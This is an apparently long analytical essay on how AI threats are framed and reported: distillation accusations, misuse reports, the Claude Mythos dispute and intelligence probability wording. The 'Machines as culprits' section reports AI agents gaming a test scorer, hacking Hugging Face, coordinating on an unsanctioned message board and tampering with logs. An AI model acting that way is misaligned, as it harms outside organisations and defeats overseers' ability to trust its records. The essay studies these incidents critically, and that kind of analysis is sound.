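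US officials have used the language of theft anyway. Kratsios wrote of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". AI experts quoted by Shen replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export official, told Fortune that querying a model over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. Anthropic's evidence supports the narrower charges that the companies broke its terms of service and that some of the resellers used stolen cards and passwords, which is fraud regardless of what happened to the outputs.

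Journalists and databases can then broaden the charge. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic had described "corporate espionage", but the sentence Music Business Worldwide quotes from the letter uses the term "distillation attack". The OECD's AI-generated database entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) first attributes the accusation to US agencies, then refers to "this industrial-scale theft" as fact. The OECD warns on the page that such information does not represent its official views.

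### From a company to a country

In April 2026, a White House memo blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", PC Gamer reported. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". The memo's wording is careful, giving a location but leaving open who gave the orders. In September, the NSA announced a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA that has "China-Based" companies in its title.

The advisory also says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Officials may tolerate or even approve of a company breaking a foreign rival's terms of service without having planned or paid for it.

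This distinction is easy to lose. CyberScoop reported that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation was a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", but in the passage it quotes, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. Governments make industrial policy, so CyberScoop's paraphrase turned a claim about six firms into one about the state. China's response may strengthen the impression of a state policy, because a ministry spoke for the companies while Moonshot declined to comment.

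The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which American models each company targeted. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic's report doesn't name the sixth, StepFun, but names two companies that the advisory doesn't. The overlap supports both lists somewhat, but less than it seems to, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies' evidence about OpenAI, Google and xAI models would be a better check on Anthropic's claims if it came from those companies' own logs.

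### Machines as culprits

Three disclosures in 2026 raised a similar problem, but with machines instead of companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, behaviour that later led to its supply-chain experiment with GPT-6 Astra.

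OpenAI titled its own account a technical report on the "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident", which doesn't show who attacked whom. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) begins more plainly, by stating that "OpenAI agents" used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Readers learn who ran the agents and what the agents did before any theory about why. "Unsanctioned" is a good word for such reports because it means only that nobody had given permission, without committing the author to a view on whether the model understood that.

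People usually call an employee "rogue" for turning against an employer, so "rogue AI" suggests that a machine has developed aims of its own and that its developer is another victim. This is an odd description of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. With so many agents involved, it makes more sense to look for something they had in common, such as their training or their task, than for a bad individual.

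The evidence about motive also points to the task. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reported that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the *scorer*, the program that marks the test, into accepting cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that they apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. On this account, the agents were pursuing a good score on OpenAI's own test by unauthorized means, which is alarming, but they weren't rebelling against OpenAI or acting on a grudge against Hugging Face.

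This evidence is limited. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. The count of 1,200 agents covers 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they could not assume the written record was accurate. "Motive" here is shorthand for a pattern in what the agents wrote and did, and the investigators could test it better by changing the scorer and seeing whether the attacks stopped.

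Most readers will take "escaped" to mean that the machine wanted to get out, as a prisoner would, although the word can also describe gas leaking from a pipe. If METR is right about the scorer, getting out was at most a means to a better score. The word also draws attention away from the people who built the test environment and decided that it was secure.

"Misconfigured" puts the responsibility back on people, though without identifying who made the mistake. Its weakness is that it can make the model's behaviour look like an automatic result of a wrong setting. A bad setting explains why a model could reach an outside organisation, but not why it attacked one. Both factors matter:

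chance of harm = chance that the model attempts the action × chance that the attempt gets through

If a model attempts an outside attack in 8% of runs and 5% of those attempts succeed, about 4 runs in 1,000 will cause harm. Halving either percentage halves that number. Readers told only that the test was misconfigured will think about how often attacks succeed, while those told that the AI went rogue will think about how often it attempts them. People can influence the attempts too. In AISI's experiment with Astra, adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced them.

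One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That is reasonable if the attack resulted from how developers train their models, because other models may then have the same tendency. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to check whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. Without those checks, a company could retire a notorious model and then train the same tendency into its next one.

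Praising a machine can make it seem like a person as easily as blaming it can. One agent classified the activity as malicious and declined to take part, and a reader asked for its name so that people could honour it. But another copy of the same model might well have taken part if it had received different messages.

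## How cases are selected and whose interests that serves

The public reads about an attempt at misuse only if the developer's systems flag the account, an investigator has time for it, the logs contain enough detail, and the company thinks the case is worth publishing. Some kinds of misuse get through each step more easily than others, so published cases are poor evidence of how common misuse is, even when every detail in them is right.

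### Notable cases and typical ones

Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. That is a sensible way to choose cases for a warning, since defenders learn little from another routine romance scam. But Anthropic also draws general trends from these cases. The first in its section on cyberattacks is that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

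Taken literally, that claim is only about what is possible, so one good case could prove it. The case would need a sophisticated attack by someone who could not have managed it without AI. Anthropic has decent evidence of a sophisticated attack. In one intrusion, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers' own skill is harder to judge, because Anthropic sees it mostly through their conversations with Claude, and people who leave the work to a model may look less capable than they are. The evidence about one affiliate's skill is mixed, since he downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords, but also exposed the address of one of his own servers.

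The claim that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of actor could rest on a single example from each class, and Anthropic picked its examples partly because they were new. Many readers will take the claim to mean that amateurs now commonly carry out such attacks, which the cases can't show.

Picking the most striking cases can make threats appear to worsen when they haven't. If investigators review 100 cases one year and 400 the next, and publish the five most serious each time, they publish the worst 5% in the first year and the worst 1.25% in the second. The second report will probably be more alarming even if the attackers are no more dangerous than before.

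### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has a better source for claims about trends. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted the techniques described in a summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

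They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so that a user who builds working malware, but has no known victim, would score above zero. That makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but it also means, as they acknowledge, that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

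The typical account differs from the cases in the September report. About 69% of the actors used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it to evade detection. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, or getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack. The two periods overlap by only a few months, so attackers may have changed, but much of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic chose the cases.

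The study's most striking result is that the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of actors is growing and that their actions carry more risk. The first conclusion doesn't follow from a rising share. The 832 accounts are also only those with enough detail to classify, and the study doesn't give the total number of bans. As for the second conclusion, the study concedes that better detection may have contributed to the rise. An invented example shows how large that contribution could be:

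| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-risk actors using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk actors using the model | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Medium-risk actors detected and banned | 25% = 250 | 60% = 600 |
| Low-risk actors detected and banned | 25% = 500 | 25% = 500 |
| Medium-risk share of all bans | 33% | 55% |

The actors are the same in both halves, but the medium-risk share of bans rises almost exactly as it did in Anthropic's data. The general rule is:

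odds among bans = odds among actors × (detection rate for medium-risk actors ÷ detection rate for low-risk actors)

In Anthropic's data, the odds that a banned account was medium-risk or higher rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of roughly 2.5. Changes in detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching riskier actors relative to the others, which is possible in a year but would be a big change. If it became only 1.5 times better, and had caught both groups equally well at first, the true share of actors who were medium-risk or higher would still have risen from 33% to about 46%.

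Some of the increase is therefore probably real. The techniques that became more common are ones that attackers use after getting into a network, such as listing its user accounts (up 8.9%). But these shifts are small, and the median actor used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. When many accounts score close to a cut-off, a modest change in scores can greatly change the share above it. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would raise the share from 33% to 56%. Readers would learn more from the average score for each half than from the share above a cut-off.

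The study also offers some evidence on the claim about sophisticated attackers. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. This supports Anthropic's trend better than a handful of chosen cases does, though the score measures how concerning an account is, not what the attacker achieved. The study may also miss the most skilled attackers, if they avoid bans or never use Claude.

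Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, with an average score of 56.4 compared with 46.8 overall. But they also write that their scoring gives such techniques the highest weight, so part of this gap presumably comes from the weighting.

Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. That is good for security, but it will make the next group of banned accounts look more dangerous even if the attackers stay the same.

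### Victims who can't pay

Security companies faced questions about which cases they report long before AI developers did. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab wrote the other 71. The researchers expected the companies to neglect attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and nonprofit groups, because public reports advertise a company's paid services and these victims can rarely afford them.

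Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (3.5%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. When companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed more attacks to other governments, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, than to these three.

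The 13% is weak evidence by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. A comparison within one hacking group is more convincing. The security company SecureWorks found that civil society made up 36% of the targets in a 2016 phishing campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, but only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. In another case, Trend Micro's list of indicators included a domain with "tibetnews" in its name, but its account of the victims mentioned only government, healthcare, transport and technology.

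Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society. Deibert also runs Citizen Lab, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The paper's data can't establish why the companies left these victims out. Companies see their customers' networks best, and may never have noticed many of the attacks on people who weren't customers. The Trend Micro case suggests limited visibility isn't the whole explanation, and I expect commercial interest accounts for a good part of the rest.

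AI developers select cases in much the same way as security companies. A researcher at a security company told Maschmeyer and colleagues that a public report needs "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before", which is very close to Anthropic's "notable and novel". But a developer sees the attacker's account and not the victim's network, so a victim doesn't have to be a customer to appear in its reports. Anthropic's September report has a section on surveillance, with cases involving dissidents, and the report's cases extend to Mali, Kenya and Bangladesh. The report's biggest gap is probably attackers who run a model on their own computers, because no developer has those logs. Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic found any misuse by the US government or its allies and left it out.

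Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reports are a rich source but are missing a "significant chunk" of the activity that may threaten an organisation. Much the same practical lesson applies to both kinds of report.

### Why a defender sees worse attacks

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, has a much lower opinion of AI-assisted attacks than the developers do. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), she told a conference in Dublin on 11 November that AI has often made attacks less effective, and called the idea that it automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Her team frequently finds AI-written malware that doesn't work. The fraud group TA4903 used to send convincing emails in the name of US government bodies, but since it adopted AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines and are sometimes blank. In August, attackers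 used language models to write an exploit for a chain of three browser flaws, but it was so noisy that defenders could easily spot it.

Larson, like Volexity, sees the attack but not the prompts. Her evidence on whether an attack works is therefore better than a developer's, but she has to recognise the use of AI from the result, which is easier when the result is bad. If 1,000 phishing emails were written with AI, half of them good and half sloppy, and an analyst recognised AI in 60% of the sloppy ones and 5% of the good ones, she would identify 300 sloppy emails and 25 good ones. About 92% of the AI emails she identified would be sloppy, compared with 50% of all 1,000.

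Anthropic's selection works in the opposite direction, since an attacker whose malware never runs is unlikely to be among its most notable cases. Both accounts could be accurate about different parts of the same population. Larson agrees with Anthropic that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks, and thinks its biggest effect is to make known flaws faster and easier to exploit. They disagree mainly about how often this leads to a better attack, and neither has a random sample of attacks that could settle the question.

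### Is danger good marketing?

A common explanation for alarming reports is that they sell the product. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) calls them perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is a frightening story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 that left out the human prompts and interventions. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read all documents published with a model as advertising to customers and investors. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes a joke that Sam Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by saying nobody should let it build its product.

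A related argument, made in an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that talk of danger helps large companies fend off regulation and gain more control over the technology. This could happen if officials come to depend on the companies for expertise. But frightening claims can also bring restrictions. Fort writes in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Anthropic abruptly withdrew Mythos from customers after a US government directive suspended access for foreign nationals. Fort's company competes with Mythos and was using this claim to attract customers, but such an order would be a real drawback of a reputation for danger.

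The simplest rival explanation is that developers think they have a duty to warn people. Anthropic gives this as its reason for publishing misuse cases. A warning is more believable if it costs the developer money, and the commentator Rob Wiblin argued that Anthropic was giving up enormous revenue by not releasing Mythos Preview. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that he never explained his estimate, and that Anthropic may have been building excitement for an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. Neither Wiblin nor the paper gives direct evidence of what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

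Companies also have reasons to understate danger. If a developer documents a risk and sells the model anyway, anyone who later sues can use that document as evidence. Before a share sale, impressive capabilities may raise the price, but the prospect of lawsuits or a government ban may lower it. Companies that let anyone download their models have an especially strong reason to play down danger, because they can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them later. Understatement is also harder to catch than exaggeration, because critics can challenge an alarming report but rarely know when a company has decided not to write one.

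Governments have similar conflicts of interest. Frightening cases help an agency that wants a bigger budget, while a minister trying to attract AI companies has reason to prefer reassuring ones. Governments also can't be relied on to report the threats to civil society that security companies leave out, since Maschmeyer and colleagues point out that state security agencies are the main source of those threats.

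As with the distillation accusations, a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false. A dishonest company with an ordinary model could publish the same announcement as an honest company with a dangerous one, so readers learn more from evidence that the dishonest company would struggle to produce, such as repairs by outside programmers or good results in tests run by others.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

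Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these explanations because Anthropic made strong claims about it and kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

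Anthropic described three of its findings in some detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The maintainers of all three projects have since fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

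The total of "thousands" is harder to check. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is calculated from a text and is practically impossible to produce without it. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that it had written them by April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are or whether the maintainers agree that they exist.

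Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a larger number in the press. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model can find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". He was describing what the model could find, not what it had found, so this doesn't contradict the announcement, but readers could easily mistake his number for a result.

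In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the testers had made the job easier by turning off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. He also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he accepted that the demonstration was a reason to improve regulation and security.

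His first objection is fair for any result obtained without sandboxing, but it doesn't affect the flaws that maintainers have fixed in released software. The strength of his third objection depends on which measure is used. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype*, makes a similar argument from a cybersecurity benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He calls the difference solid incremental progress. But the same scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, so a company that wanted to impress people could cite them just as easily.

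The evidence for the second objection comes largely from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained flaws Mythos had found. All eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully identified the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Finding a flaw in a short extract is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system, and Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that these models could do the whole job.

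AISLE later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code. Three of them still reported a flaw in every run, and only one was right every time. False alarms matter because most code is sound. If 10 functions out of 10,000 contain a flaw, a model that catches all 10 but flags half of the others will produce about 5,000 false alarms.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes a closer comparison by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep told several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for flaws in the specific files where Mythos had found them. None found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. The essay also reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, apparently advises AISLE and used its research as his main evidence when he dismissed Mythos. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, Schneier says many smaller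 models are just as capable, which goes well beyond what AISLE showed. If he were right, that would not be reassuring, because anyone could already download these abilities.

Independent results on Mythos itself are mixed:

| Source | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 73% success on expert-level hacking tasks | The tasks test separate skills |
| ExploitBench | Full control with 16–18 of 41 browser-engine flaws, compared with 1–2 for GPT-5.5 | The flaws were already known |
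| XBOW | Much better than earlier models at finding possible flaws | GPT-5.5 is probably better value for most uses |
| Firefox | 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April 2026 came from Mythos | The count doesn't show what other models would have found |
| curl | One low-severity flaw | Other AI tools had already searched the code |

The curl result attracted the most attention. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains this widely used program for transferring data, had expected a long list of flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he stressed that "vulnerability" in the title was singular. Posting as bagder, in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability*, he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools. His result is a useful corrective to the hype, but those earlier tools had already found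 a dozen or more flaws. If curl originally had 15 flaws that a tool could find, and 13 had already been found and fixed, a perfect tool would find only two.

Anthropic's claim holds up best for writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos a "step-change" in this ability and says that was a main reason for its limited release. The gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench supports the "step-change" description. The claim is weaker for hacking in general because, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI found that both models had substantially exceeded its forecast of progress. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

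These results don't show why Anthropic presented Mythos as it did. It reported flaws to people who could fix them, which is consistent with a duty to warn, but the project also introduced a product to some of the world's largest software buyers. Once their free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic could easily have had both motives, to warn and to sell. Marcus was right that the public got an exaggerated idea of the immediate danger, but the critics who treated Mythos as an ordinary model with good publicity were probably further from the truth.

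The outside results are also selective, because an organisation with hundreds of flaws to report has an impressive story about its security work, while one that found nothing may not bother to publish. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, reported a dramatic increase in the flaws it found with several AI models, but the former penetration tester could find no breakdown of how many came from Mythos. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many projects Mythos had searched, how long it spent on each, and how many produced no confirmed flaw.

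## How governments word threat assessments and model tests

American and British intelligence agencies have official scales of probability for words such as "likely", whereas OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is not on such a scale. These scales make a government's claims easier to check, but only if its analysts use them. The US agencies did not use theirs in the AI section of their latest public assessment.

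### Likelihood and confidence

The American rules followed an intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels for its judgements without explaining what the levels meant. American forces invaded five months later and searched for the weapons but did not find them. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on the quality of intelligence analysis, including how well analysts express uncertainty.

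ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains the current rules, which separate *likelihood*, the chance that something will happen, from *confidence*, how well founded the analysts think their judgement is. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the subject. For example, someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that heads has a 50% chance, while someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election may give each a 50% chance with very low confidence.

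Low confidence in a judgement means roughly that the next piece of evidence could change it a lot. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an event at 70%, one because it happened in 700 of 1,000 similar cases and the other because it happened in 7 of 10. If they then learn of ten more cases in which it never happened, the first analyst's estimate falls to 69% and the second's to 35%. Intelligence analysts rarely have such exact counts, but the same idea applies to their judgements.

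British analysts use the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the body that leads on standards for their profession. The two scales are similar but not identical:

| US terms | Probability | Nearest UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
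| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales differ most around the middle. American analysts use "unlikely" for probabilities from 20% to 45%, but British analysts would call the top of that range a "realistic possibility". A reader who doesn't know the yardstick could easily take "realistic possibility" to mean 10%, or 70%.

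The US directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the analysts have little evidence, or that they doubt the attack will happen. It is clearer to write that an attack is likely and explain in a second sentence that confidence is low because the judgement relies on one source.

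Even correct use of the words can mislead when a threat has several steps. Suppose analysts judge it likely that a criminal group will obtain a capable model, likely that a group with the model will get into a water company's network, and likely that a group inside the network will cut off the supply. Many readers would conclude that the group will probably cut off the supply. But the probabilities multiply:

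- at the bottom of the range, 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17
- at the top of the range, 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51

The whole sequence therefore has about a 17–51% chance of happening. On the US scale, this range extends from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance", which is still below "likely".

Readers can also underestimate a threat if an assessment covers only the typical group. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of success and act independently, any one of them is "very unlikely" to succeed, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

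Neither scale includes "may", "could" or "has the potential to". These terms apply to almost anything that isn't impossible, and readers agree much less about what "possible" means than about what "likely" means.

### AI in the 2026 US assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment mostly covers the year ahead. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) based the 2026 edition on information available up to 14 March. Its top concerns are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI isn't on that list, despite the title of The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*.

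AI has its own section of about a page. The agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, and that it could help design weapons, affect cyberattack and cyberdefence, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. They also write that China aims to displace the US as the world leader in AI by 2030.

The AI section contains none of the directive's likelihood terms and no confidence level. The agencies write that AI's impact "will increase" and that AI "has the potential" to do various things. They are more exact elsewhere, writing that hackers will "almost certainly" continue their attacks and projecting that missile threats to the US will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI section may lack probabilities partly because much of it is background on the technology, which doesn't need them. But a probability would be useful for the claim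 about weapons design, because "has the potential" could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance.

The agencies never mention AI in their cyber section, although OpenAI had begun treating a model as High in cybersecurity a month before the assessment. They also don't mention it when they warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to novel biological threats. These omissions don't show whether the developers or the agencies judged the danger better, but anyone who read only the assessment would not know that developers were worried about AI's role in cyber and biological threats.

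The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the document is reassuring. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), he quotes three sentences from it and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies say about the dangers of AI. In them, the agencies say that humans must keep control of the machines, that some applications carry risks that need careful engineering before wide deployment, and that emerging technologies will significantly affect national security.

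His count is wrong because it leaves out the agencies' statement that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests", their statement that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American security advantages, and their passage on weapons design and cyber operations. Some of these passages are about competition between countries, so the total depends on what counts as a danger of AI. But the sentence about new risks clearly belongs in the count, and it is hard to reconcile with his summary that the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there".

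He is right that the agencies mention no human extinction, superintelligence or machine uprising. This omission is good evidence that they aren't worried only if worried agencies would have mentioned these dangers. They could reasonably leave a danger they expected in ten years out of a document about the next year, although the missile projection shows that they sometimes look that far ahead.

The age of Klippenstein's sources matters more. He published in September, but the agencies had stopped collecting information more than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His second main source, a Department of Homeland Security assessment, dates from the autumn of 2024. His article is therefore decent evidence of what the agencies were willing to publish before most of the events that alarmed people in 2026,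 but weak evidence of what they thought when he wrote it.

The agencies' leaders have gone further in speeches. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March. In the prepared remarks that ODNI published, she said AI innovation "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace. The written assessment does not use a proper likelihood word such as "likely" on this point. She also warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is much stronger wording than anything in the assessment's AI section.

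Gabbard's one example was an extortion campaign in August 2025, in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. She didn't name the actors or the tool, or estimate how much the tool contributed. Defense One described the operation as "China-run", which her published remarks don't support.

Writers often treat the speech and the document as one source. For example, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* takes a phrase about China from the speech and attributes it to the document. The mistake is harmless because the document has almost the same phrase. But a writer who made the same mistake with the speech's line about autonomous machines would present one official's rhetoric as the written judgement of all the agencies.

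Some critics thought the assessment was too mild. Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that it hedges on specific cyber operations that adversaries are carrying out now. The agencies bluntly call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, so "hedges" is not quite the right word, but the cyber section does lack detail. It names neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon, and secrecy can't explain the omission of Salt Typhoon, because the US cyber defence agency had used that name in a public advisory seven months earlier.

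The agencies do describe one recent operation. On 11 March, a group linked to Iran claimed responsibility for an attack on an American medical technology company. The agencies rightly report the damage, 200,000 erased systems and 50 terabytes of stolen data, as the group's own claim. Hackers have good reason to exaggerate, so a reader should not cite either number as a finding of US intelligence.

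Montgomery and Yang are less critical of the technology chapter, which they think rightly connects AI and quantum computing to the defence of critical infrastructure. Their praise is too generous to the AI section, which mentions cyber operations once and doesn't mention infrastructure. The quantum computing section does discuss the encryption that protects financial and medical data.

### Britain's forecasts of AI and cyberattacks

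The NCSC has used the British yardstick on AI at least twice. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Both combine classified intelligence with published material and what the centre learns from industry and academics. These are some of the main judgements:

| Published | Judgement | Wording | Yardstick |
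|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| May 2025 | Attackers are using AI to support existing tactics | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| May 2025 | This will increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable unless defences improve significantly | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |

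The first wording comes from ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them*, the next two from ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, and the last from Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*.

The judgement in the first row covers any way in which AI could affect attacks, while the one in the third row covers only the use of AI to support existing tactics. The change from "almost certainly" to "highly likely" therefore doesn't show that the centre had become less worried. The fourth judgement has a condition attached, so whether critical systems become more vulnerable depends partly on what their owners do, and a newspaper that left out the condition would overstate the judgement.

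The centre used the same vocabulary for AI developers, judging that they will "almost certainly" put speed ahead of adequate security in the rush to release new models, according to an NCSC press release. An outsider would struggle to test that judgement because "adequate" has no agreed meaning here.

ISMS.online thinks many of the 2024 predictions came true, but it sells security compliance services and benefits when customers take such warnings seriously. The main forecast was also hard to get wrong, because attacks may increase for many reasons. A higher total doesn't show that AI raised it unless someone can estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI. The best support for the forecasts probably comes from people with no wish to flatter the technology, such as Selena Larson of Proofpoint. She thinks AI has often lowered the quality of attacks, but agrees that it has increased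 their speed and scale.

One correct forecast is also weak evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Suppose an overconfident agency gives a 95% probability to events that happen 80% of the time. Any single forecast will still probably come true. Over ten independent forecasts, the agency has about an 11% chance of getting them all right, compared with about 60% for an agency whose 95% is accurate. To show that events it calls "almost certain" happen 95% of the time, the NCSC would need to publish a long list of its past judgements with the outcomes.

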